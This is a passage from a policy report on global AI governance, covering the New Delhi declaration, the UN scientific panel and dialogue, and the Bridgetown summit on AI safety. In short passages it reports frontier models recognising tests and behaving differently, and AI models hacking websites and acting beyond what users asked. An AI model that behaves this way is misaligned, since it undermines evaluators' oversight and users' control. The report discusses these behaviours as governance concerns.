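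News reports give different figures for the number of endorsements, mainly because some count only countries while others include international organisations, and because more countries joined after the summit.

| Source of the count | Countries | Organisations | Total | Newly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's technology minister, 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| Early list on an Indian embassy's website | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
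| India's technology ministry, 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala |
| Later list from India's foreign ministry | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The best figure for the number of countries and international organisations that have joined the New Delhi Declaration is now 92, from the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives 86, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, and Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) explains the rise from 88 to 91.

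The United States, China, Britain and Russia endorsed the declaration. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the list of endorsers.

Washington had become no friendlier to global rules when it endorsed the declaration. In New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build on American technology instead (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune). But the declaration gave the United States little to object to, since it stresses national sovereignty and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), was struck that it also leaves out the UN's scientific panel and dialogue. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing very different approaches to AI. That credit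 is fair, though the balance was easier to reach because the declaration requires little of anyone.

### The seven pillars

The declaration has seven parts, which India called "chakras" or pillars. A working group prepared each one.

| Pillar | What the signatories supported | Document or platform attached |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Cheaper, wider access to what countries need to develop and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
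| Economic growth and social good | Spreading successful uses, including open-source ones | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures and technical solutions | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |
| Science | Removing barriers to research infrastructure | Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Wider access to knowledge, services and opportunities | Platform for exchanging lessons |
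| Human capital | AI literacy, retraining and training of officials | Guiding principles and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy and costs less | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

Six of the seven pillars are mainly about benefits. They cover the use of AI and some of the means to build it, but include almost nothing about giving poorer countries a share of AI companies' income or a vote on the rules. The third pillar deals with risk but does not mention catastrophe, frontier models or loss of control.

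The signatories only "take note of" most of the attached documents, which in diplomacy means acknowledging them without promising to follow them. A country can therefore endorse the declaration and ignore the Charter without breaking its word. The declaration also contains no sums of money, deadlines or arrangements for reporting progress.

### The Charter and the Commons

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs, and strengthen countries' ability to keep AI services running. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, about a quarter as many as endorsed the declaration.

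A related platform, MAITRI, is meant to connect governments and researchers with the building blocks of AI so that countries don't each have to start from nothing. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Saurabh Garg, who chaired the working group, compared MAITRI with India's public systems for digital identity and payments. Those systems reached hundreds of millions of people, which is encouraging, but the Indian state ran the identity system and could require other public bodies to use it. The Charter gives a university in Malawi that needs computing time no right to demand it from anyone.

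The Global AI Impact Commons is more modest than it sounds. In The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons*, Abhishek Singh, the head of India's AI programme, describes it as a repository of AI uses that countries can share. NeGD (2026), the Indian government's digital services division, likewise calls it a collection of use cases and success stories. Before the summit, some reports had suggested that India wanted an international agreement on a "global AI commons", which might have meant shared models or computing power.

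Such a collection could still be useful. Many AI projects work in a pilot but never spread, partly because officials elsewhere don't hear about them or can't tell what they would cost to copy. Each entry in the Commons follows a standard format that sets out the tool's results, its partners, and the money, technology and staff it needs. According to its entry, Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms, needs modest resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition. Courts in Africa are now trying it. A justice minister in Ghana could use the entry to judge whether her courts had the staff to run it.

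The weakness of the Commons is how its stories are chosen. If governments and companies submit only successes, readers will learn little about what usually happens. The GPT-4 adviser for Kenyan businesses may have hurt the weakest firms, and an aid agency planning a similar project would need that finding more than another success story. Singh and colleagues recommend adding projects that failed or caused harm. They also warn that the Commons will go out of date without permanent staff and funding. These criticisms come from Carnegie India, which helped to create the Commons. The post-deployment review that the Oxford workshop proposed for the summit would have looked for harms from the start.

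The closest thing to a safety project was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that countries can adapt. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluating systems in the Global South. The Trusted AI Commons appears to be the same idea with "safety" dropped from the name. It could save the health ministry that wants to test an American model in Tigrinya from having to write every test itself. It would help much less with tests for the most dangerous abilities.

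### Two promises from the companies

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI, made two promises by signing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

The first was to publish evidence of how people use AI. The companies would analyse real conversations and tasks, remove personal details, and release totals that show, for example, what kinds of work people give to AI. Governments could then better understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the results are due by the next summit.

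The Philippine labour ministry could use such data to learn whether foreign clients were automating the work that the country's call centres do. But the companies would decide which figures to release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar studies before they signed. Usage figures also can't show whether the users are better off.

The second promise was to test models more thoroughly across languages, cultures and real situations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes plans for companies and governments to develop datasets, tests and expertise for under-represented languages. Companies can choose their own tools and methods.

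*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this promise a massive step forward, because companies had long judged their models mainly in English. It also explains how a company could keep the promise badly, for example by translating an English medical test into Hindi. The translated test would probably contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a model could score well and still fail Indian patients. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to write the questions, independent researchers to run the tests, and companies to publish detailed results. They cite Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers, who know how patients describe their symptoms.

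This promise came closer than anything else agreed in New Delhi to combining the two aims, because tests in local languages can expose weak safeguards as well as bad advice. But the companies promised only to test whether their models are effective, and a developer could do that for every major African language without checking whether the safeguards work.

No independent body has to check either promise. The Asia Group expects companies to report through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, in which developers describe their own practices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

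### Where the money went

India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected the summit to bring more than $200 billion of AI and related investment into the country within two years. That schedule looks optimistic. The two largest pledges were $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from the Adani Group by 2035, so much of the money would arrive after those two years, if at all.

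Most of it was also for India. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, but companies invest where they expect customers, reliable power and skilled staff, and few of the poorest countries have all three. In New Delhi, the UN Secretary-General proposed a fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, but the declaration does not mention it.

Even for India, the investment has drawbacks. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that data centres there used about 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and will need 358 billion by 2030. Most of the centres are in five cities that are already short of water, and nearly 600 million Indians live with high to extreme water stress. India does not require a full environmental assessment before a company builds a data centre. The seventh pillar encourages efficiency, but it gives people no way to stop construction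 if their wells run dry.

In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) see a wider pattern of countries in the Global South offering their land, resources and populations to help companies expand. They think the pattern is especially clear in Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that India joined during the summit. Indian officials could answer that the alternative is to keep importing AI services from data centres abroad, which would bring India even less income and control.

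### Did the series abandon extreme risk?

Shortly before the New Delhi meeting, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time". After the meeting, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risk, told Fortune that participants had discussed loss of control, national security and child safety in the corridors more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. Komaitis regretted that the declaration had no enforceable safety standards and no way to deal with known harms such as bias, surveillance and job losses.

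The four declarations broadly support the claim of dilution.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul (leaders) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed | 28 | 10 | 58 | 90 |
| African countries among them | 3 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| United States signed? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China signed? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| References to AI safety (Singh and colleagues' count) | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
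| Mentions catastrophic harm? | Yes | No | No | No |

Counting words is a crude method. The Seoul declaration refers to safety almost as often as the Bletchley text but is much less specific about the danger, and several of the Paris references are to the earlier summits. But these limits are unlikely to explain the last row, which shows that no leaders' text in the series described catastrophic harm after Bletchley Park.

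Attention to poorer countries was not necessarily what pushed extreme risk aside. The word "catastrophic" had already gone from the leaders' declaration in Seoul, which only rich countries signed. In Paris, Britain wanted more on security and the United States wanted less regulation. Days after that summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the American government turned its own AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with national security as a priority. Both bodies still test models for some of the worst dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the new names suggest that the language of safety had lost favour in Washington and London before India took over the summit.

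Defenders of the New Delhi summit think it gave the series a legitimacy it had lacked. Singh and colleagues believe India showed that the companies building frontier models need not define the global conversation, and that a developing country can set terms that the major powers accept. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomes the focus on spreading AI, arguing that long-term economic gains come more from wide use of a technology than from the most advanced research. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, published before the summit on a website run by the OECD, argued that the next phase of AI would depend on whether billions of people could use it safely, affordably and accountably.

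There is good evidence that the host influenced the agenda. The UN's Advisory Body had complained in 2024 that the main initiatives neglected access to computing power. At the New Delhi summit, access to AI resources had its own pillar and charter. India had wanted the subject on the agenda, and it would probably have been less prominent at a summit in London.

The claim to represent the developing world is weaker. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration, more than at any earlier summit but fewer than a quarter of the continent's countries. Malawi has not signed any of the four texts. India also has engineers, large companies and a huge market, and the investment announcements suited it far better than they would suit Malawi. The list of endorsers does not show which governments saw a draft early enough to change it.

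Other critics thought the summit also did too little for ordinary people. Amnesty International called it "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, and argued that AI in India contributes to mass surveillance. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, was more hopeful. He told Fortune that, beyond the photographs of Silicon Valley executives, he had seen countries and communities eager for open-source AI suited to their cultures.

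The two camps are partly judging different things. A summit can gain legitimacy because more countries take part and still do less about the danger that led to the first meeting. The New Delhi declaration didn't fund a generous programme for poor countries, so such a programme can't be what displaced extreme risk. Both aims suffered because governments agreed only to what required no sacrifice from them.

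### The International AI Safety Report

Work on extreme risk continued outside the declarations. At Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned a scientific report on the dangers of advanced AI and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

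The report reviews existing research and says how strong the evidence is, but does not recommend policies. It groups the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and covers biological weapons and loss of control as well as fraud, bias and lost jobs. Governments that disagree about what to do can still start from the same account of what researchers know.

By the 2026 edition, the evidence on extreme risk had become more worrying. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

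The report is also useful for the second aim. It estimated that fewer than one person in ten used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some richer countries. Bhatia and colleagues cite its finding that AI's abilities are uneven and that systems do especially badly outside English. About 30 governments, including those of India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition. This gave lower-income countries a role in the work on risk that they had not had in the smaller Bletchley group on testing.

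The report can't make anyone act, however, and none of the four declarations mentions it, even though three were signed within weeks of a new version. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, now covers many of the same topics with members from more countries. If governments have to choose which to support, the older report's advantage is its detailed work on frontier models, while the panel is directly linked to talks open to every UN member.

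### What the summits had delivered by late 2026

Governments and companies have had less time to act on the most recent summit promises, so a simple count of promises kept would be unfair to those.

| Promise | Position in late 2026 | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of frontier models (Bletchley Park) | British and American bodies still exist, under new names | Preventing catastrophe |
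| Shared scientific understanding of risk (Bletchley Park) | One interim and two full reports | Preventing catastrophe |
| Cooperation between safety institutes (Seoul) | An international network has existed since November 2024, with Kenya as its only African member | Preventing catastrophe |
| Company safety thresholds (Seoul) | Most signatories have published a framework | Preventing catastrophe |
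| Public interest AI platform (Paris) | Current AI exists, with $400 million at its launch | Benefits |
| UN panel and dialogue (Paris) | Both have begun work | Both |
| Charter and Impact Commons (New Delhi) | India has published the Charter and opened the Commons | Benefits |
| Data on AI use (New Delhi) | Due by the next summit | Benefits |

The first two summits produced organisations with staff, while New Delhi has so far produced mostly documents. The official list, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, has twelve items, including the declaration itself and texts on child safety and climate. The difference is partly a matter of time, because building an institute takes longer than writing a declaration. It also reflects who would have to pay, since Britain could fund a testing institute for its own protection, but wider access to computing power would require richer countries or companies to pay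 for people elsewhere.

The table also shows that a commitment can be "delivered" without achieving its purpose. A company delivers a safety framework by publishing it, whether or not the framework would stop a dangerous release. The Commons is open, but nobody has yet measured whether any ministry has copied a tool from it and whether patients or pupils did better as a result.

### Geneva, June 2027

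The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN event that demonstrates practical uses of AI. NDTV (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rosti announced it in July 2026 with two priorities:

- promoting AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all
- fostering the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI

Rosti said that innovation and responsibility reinforce each other. The priorities include both aims again, and the word "safe" is back after being absent in New Delhi. But the second priority is about safe *use*, and a hospital can use a model carefully while its developer trains a far more dangerous one. Much will therefore depend on whether the Swiss hosts interpret that phrase to cover how companies build and test frontier systems.

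The Geneva summit will also be the first chance to see whether the companies have published their data on AI use. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* calls for standardised monitoring that would let governments, researchers and communities verify such results themselves. Without a common format, the thirteen companies could publish figures that cannot be compared.

Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland also start talks on an international institution, modelled on CERN, that would independently audit AI models. Large companies and a few state institutes now carry out most such audits, which are expensive. Developing countries could use the new institution's tools and take part in its work, so a single budget would pay for tests of dangerous abilities and for tests of whether a model works in a Malawian clinic. The United States would probably oppose the institution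 if it looked like global governance. Washington might more readily accept a laboratory that published its findings and left each government to decide how to respond, as long as developers agreed to hand over their models.

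## The United Nations track from Geneva to Bridgetown

The United Nations (UN) has to give all 193 member states a seat, while a summit host can choose whom to invite. Since 2024 those states have asked the UN to work on both aims at once, mainly through a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue.

### How the UN took on both aims

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China led the July resolution, on capacity-building. The US-led resolution also asks states to help developing countries close digital divides. The Chinese-led resolution calls for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which looks like a criticism of American limits on technology exports. Both resolutions are non-binding, and neither singles out extreme risk.

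That September, member states agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding plan for digital cooperation. They promised to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ways to finance capacity-building through voluntary contributions. The United Nations Advisory Body had proposed the panel and the dialogue in its 2024 report, along with a capacity development network and a fund.

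Resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to UN News (2025), the Panel assesses AI's risks, opportunities and impacts and reports to the Dialogue each year. The Dialogue lets governments, companies and researchers compare approaches, but it can't make rules. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Member states chose one yearly meeting instead of the two the Advisory Body had suggested, which makes it harder for delegates to discuss extreme risk and ignore benefits for lower-income countries, or the reverse.

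### The Scientific Panel's first report

IT-Online reports that the Panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve as individuals, not for any government or company. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The members had less than five months to write their preliminary report. Guterres presented it on 1 July 2026, at the event recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

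Their main warning was that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Developers choose which test results to share, and frontier models can recognise when they are being tested. A health ministry or safety institute may therefore have to judge a model on evidence selected by its developer and distorted by the model behaving differently when tested.

The Panel also found access very unequal, with nine-tenths of the computing power of the largest known AI clusters located in the United States and China. Benefits are uneven too, partly because AI makes serious mistakes in languages such as Tigrinya.

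The Panel reviews existing research and does not tell governments what to do, so its report can't settle how much to spend on each aim. The Panel also depends on what companies publish. In September Guterres invited outside experts, including staff at frontier developers and safety institutes, to contribute to its work. Their help could give the Panel knowledge it lacks, but it would also give companies a chance to influence what the Panel writes about them.

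### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told delegates that companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He wanted safety, especially children's safety, to come first in any agreement, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. He also called for access for the billions of people who can't yet use AI.

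Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. That number is probably too high, though it is close to the Advisory Body's count of 118 states that had joined none of the main initiatives by 2024. If both figures were right, the Dialogue would have reached almost all of the states that had been left out. But 111 newcomers would leave at most 82 of the UN's 193 members with earlier experience, and 90 countries are listed as endorsing the New Delhi declaration. Either some of them endorsed it without discussing it, or Guterres was using a narrower definition of a discussion. The Dialogue still clearly brought in many governments that the earlier meetings had missed.

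### What governments ranked first

A UN consultation before the meeting drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

The consultation is some evidence that states care more about AI's benefits and everyone else cares more about its dangers. This difference matters because governments, not companies or universities, decide what the UN does. The consultation also shows why the UN should report the groups separately. Even if every member state had sent in one submission, governments would have made up only about one in eight of the total, so a simple count would have hidden their view.

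However, capacity-building and safety overlap, because capacity-building includes the ability to oversee AI. A Kenyan official and a Kenyan researcher who both wanted to train people to test foreign models might have put that goal under different categories. "Safety" can also refer to present harms, so a group that put it first was not necessarily thinking of catastrophe.

The combined result for all governments can also hide a split between rich and poor ones. Suppose 40 lower-income and 20 rich governments reply, and 35 of the lower-income ones and 5 of the rich ones put capacity-building first. Capacity-building then wins by 40 to 20, even though 15 of the 20 rich governments chose safety.

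A ranking also doesn't show how strongly anyone holds a view. A minister who rates capacity-building at ten out of ten and safety at nine gives the same ranking as one who rates safety at two. A minister may also rank capacity-building first despite thinking that preventing catastrophe matters more, because the UN can do more about skills and computing power. The people who answered had the time and interest to do so, and they may differ from those who did not answer.

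So we can't learn from the ranking whether governments would accept more danger in return for more help. To find out, the UN would have to ask about a specific trade, such as whether a state would accept inspections of its data centres if it received computing time for its universities.

### Three billion dollars and 27 centres

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He said its $3 billion target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. This is true of the very largest companies, which take in more than $300 billion a year, but being able to afford the fund doesn't mean they will pay for it.

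Shared equally among everyone in low- and middle-income countries, the fund's $3 billion would come to less than 50 cents a person. If the fund helped only the 25 low-income countries, each would get an average of $120 million, enough to train many specialists and pay for tests in local languages. The fund's managers would therefore have to choose between helping many countries a little and helping the poorest a lot. India would have a strong claim if the fund helped many countries, but almost none if it focused on the poorest.

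The fund has moved slowly. In Geneva, Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create it, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*. Later in July, he said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In November, he still described it as something he had proposed.

The network of capacity-building centres has grown faster. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July, and WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that the network had 27 centres in five regions by November. But a government can nominate an institute it already funds, so the number of centres does not show how much new help the network provides. A better measure would be how many officials from other countries the centres have trained, or how many models they have helped others test.

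| What the Advisory Body proposed in 2024 | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 40 members, a first report and shorter briefs |
| Policy dialogue | Met in July 2026, meets again in May 2027 |
| Capacity-building network | 27 centres |
| Global fund | A $3 billion target and no named donors |

Governments have set up everything on the list that mainly takes time and meetings. They have not set up the fund, which needs large new payments. Preventing catastrophe also takes money, but rich countries have a direct reason to pay for it because they would be among the victims.

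### Why the UN met in Barbados

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that the summit was a response to growing concern about AI models that had hacked into websites and taken actions their users had not asked for. He also pointed to the General Assembly that September, where 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Some of these speakers, though, may have been more interested in access to AI than in warning about its risks.

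Gill said Barbados had consistently argued that the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the solutions. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, was already well known for making this case about climate change. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer. The World Bank classifies it as high-income, so although it belongs to the global majority by region, it can speak from experience about the problems of small countries more than those of poor ones.

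*古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* ("Guterres calls for a multilateral framework to manage AI risk") (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. It also reports that Mottley called safety and inclusion inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. This is a good argument about the AI that a country's own hospitals and banks use. It is weaker for a catastrophe that begins in another country's data centre, because Barbados could be unable to stop it even with a perfect understanding of it.

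Participants held one roundtable on managing risk, including how to evaluate models, learn from incidents and prepare for emergencies, and another on access, inclusion and language. The day before, the Scientific Panel had published its brief on capacity-building. Panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that models still work much worse, and may be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. He added that more than 1,000 of these languages already have the foundations to close the gap.

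Marivate's point applies to Barbados. Its official language is English, in which AI models work best, but many people speak Bajan, an English-based creole. A tester who used only standard English could conclude that a medical chatbot was safe for Barbadians even though it misunderstood people who described their symptoms in Bajan.

### A framework within a year

Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* ("Guterres warns that AI will bring a historic shift in power") lists six elements:

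- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

Gill told reporters that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems, which could differ as long as the systems worked together. Suppose a Norwegian institute reports that a model helped with a cyberattack in 12 of 100 tests. A regulator in Nairobi can use that result only if she knows what the tests were and what counted as help. With a common method, she could accept the Norwegian result and have her own staff repeat 20 of the tests in Swahili. She would save most of the cost of testing, and the Norwegian institute would learn whether the model was more dangerous in Swahili.

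Countries could also tell each other about serious incidents and near misses. If an AI agent almost disabled a bank in Jamaica, banks in Barbados could fix the same weakness before anyone exploited it. Gill suggested that governments might deal with some of the remaining danger through insurance, or by preparing for harm they can't prevent.

Independent oversight is the hardest element. A voluntary framework gives an evaluator no power to enter a company, see an unreleased model or stop its release. Developers might cooperate because customers want tested products, but a developer with a dangerous model would have the most to lose from an honest test. For extreme risk, the framework would therefore depend on the governments that regulate frontier developers, mainly those of the United States and China.

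Guterres's deadline is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking states to develop the framework "within the next year". But at the closing press conference he called on them to "begin discussions" on it, according to dpa-AFX. Developing the framework would require a finished text by November 2027, whereas a single meeting would be enough to begin discussions. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. A text limited to those might be possible in a year.

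Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the Geneva summit in June both fall before the deadline. The G20 summit in Manchester, which Gill also named as an opportunity, is not until December.

### The call to action

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks there, and Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

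Their most practical idea was to give every country basic computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. At roughly $30,000 a chip, a Caribbean pool of 1,000 would cost $30 million, or 1% of the proposed fund, before buildings, electricity and staff. A thousand chips are far too few to train a frontier model but enough for universities to adapt existing ones. A shared pool is also easier to supervise than the same chips scattered among fifteen countries, because one operator can see who is using them and for what. The pools could therefore serve both aims if the members agreed on rules for their use.

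For now the pools are only a proposal. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* ("Greatest transfer of power in human history") describes the closing document as a political appeal by the hosts, with no firm money and no named donors for the fund. The organisers had never planned to negotiate a text. The hosts wrote more plainly about frontier AI than the governments in New Delhi had, because nobody had to agree to the wording. For the same reason, no government has promised to act.

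### Liability and an off switch

In a public conversation with Guterres, Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have an off switch to cut access to the developer's models in an emergency, and said that the right to stop using a product must be a condition of buying it.

Liability could make a developer more careful, but less so if victims are unlikely to collect. Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance each year that its AI agents will do $100 million of damage to a bank in Barbados. If it were certain to pay for the damage, a safeguard that removed the danger would be worth $1 million a year to it. But the company may have no offices or property in Barbados, and the bank would have to prove whose agent did the damage. If the bank had only a one in ten chance of collecting, the safeguard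 would be worth $100,000 a year, and a company that cared only about profit would refuse to spend $500,000 a year on it.

A Barbadian law would therefore need help from courts in the developer's home country, or a rule requiring companies to hold insurance before selling in Barbados. Even then, the law would do little about the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the deaths of millions of people and there might be no working court to order payment.

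An off switch would not stop the attack on the bank. The agent would probably be running in a foreign data centre, and its owner might never have sold anything to Barbados, in which case there would be no sale to attach a condition to. The switch would help with other problems, such as a model that began giving Barbadian nurses dangerous advice.

Mottley's bargaining position is weak too. A developer might leave Barbados, a market of fewer than 300,000 people, rather than redesign its contracts. The Caribbean countries could demand the same terms together, or Barbados could copy terms that developers had already accepted in a much larger market. Many companies would find it cheaper to offer one contract everywhere than to write a worse one for small states.

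### The case for faster diffusion

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also said that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the Global South. The two statements can be compatible, since developers could take longer over their next frontier models while schools and clinics adopt existing ones sooner, like those used in the trials in poorer countries.

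Guterres, by contrast, said that "wider deployment requires stronger safeguards," according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*, a report from Kenya. Smith can reply that safeguards take time, and that a patient without a doctor may be better off with an imperfect tool than with none. Guterres's condition still makes sense when nobody has tested the tool in the patient's language, since imperfect advice can be worse than none. It would be excessive for a crop-disease app whose advice farmers can easily ignore.

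Microsoft sells AI services, so it would profit if AI spread as Smith recommends. He may still be right, but Microsoft's interest is a reason to ask which products he means and who would pay for testing them. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria also suggest that access alone often does little.

### The Norwegian-Finnish and French calls

Two other groups of governments had already issued calls that autumn. Norway and Finland launched one of them, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, during the General Assembly in September. Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("In the corridors of the UN, an international call for oversight of AI models") lists the call's demands. Companies should be required to test their models before release, and should let independent experts assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards,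 share information about serious incidents, and ensure every country has access to the expertise needed to evaluate AI.

The signatories also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, provide ways to verify compliance, and call states together when AI's capabilities pass certain levels. This proposal goes further on extreme risk than any agreement from the four AI summits. It also offers poorer countries help in testing AI, but not cheaper access to it.

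Leaders of 20 countries supported the call at its launch. By 20 November it had the support of 32 states and the European Commission, according to Global Issues. The launch report names twelve of the countries. Nine are high-income (Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), and the others are Kenya, South Africa and Turkey. Kenya is the only one that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, and none is low-income. So the call has some support beyond the West, but very few of the named countries are among those with the most to gain from its promise of shared expertise.

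Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Security has fewer government signatories, but companies have signed it too. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and Macron told the summit three days later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Neither said how many of the states were lower-income. With at most 18 states, the call can't represent many of the world's poorer countries.

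Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a market. This would give the principles a force that the UN's framework lacks. The condition works best for large markets. If the European Union imposed it, a developer that refused would lose access to about 450 million people. Barbados could then benefit from safer models without bargaining for them. But Barbados would have had no say in the principles, and a company that found them too expensive to follow might stop selling in small markets that adopted the same condition.

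### Bridgetown and the five questions

1. A small state had an unusual amount of influence, since Barbados was a host and Mottley made demands that no large power had put forward. Most governments had much less. They did not negotiate the call to action, and there is no list of states that have accepted it. The summit was therefore better at letting a small country speak than at finding out whether others agreed.

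2. The hosts asked for action on both aims, and on extreme risk they were more specific than the leaders in Seoul, Paris or New Delhi. They wanted human control of frontier models and independent checks on them. On benefits, they concentrated on computing power, skills and a say in the rules. They offered poorer countries no share of AI companies' income, apart from what a donor might give to the fund.

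3. Only the existing institutions have anything solid behind them. The Panel can inform the framework and the 27 centres can help to train people, but no donor has backed the regional pools or the fund. Both aims lack money here, though the framework could make some progress without much of it.

4. Nobody has the job of checking whether governments respond. The deadline helps, because in November 2027 anyone will be able to see whether a framework exists. It would help more if the New York Dialogue in May had to receive a draft, with a list of the governments that had worked on it.

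5. The framework does join the two aims in its design. Its last element, support for every country, would pay for the testing and reporting that the other elements need. But support is also the element that needs a donor. If rich states adopted the other five and left it out, poorer countries would get a set of standards and no means of applying them.

### Washington and Beijing

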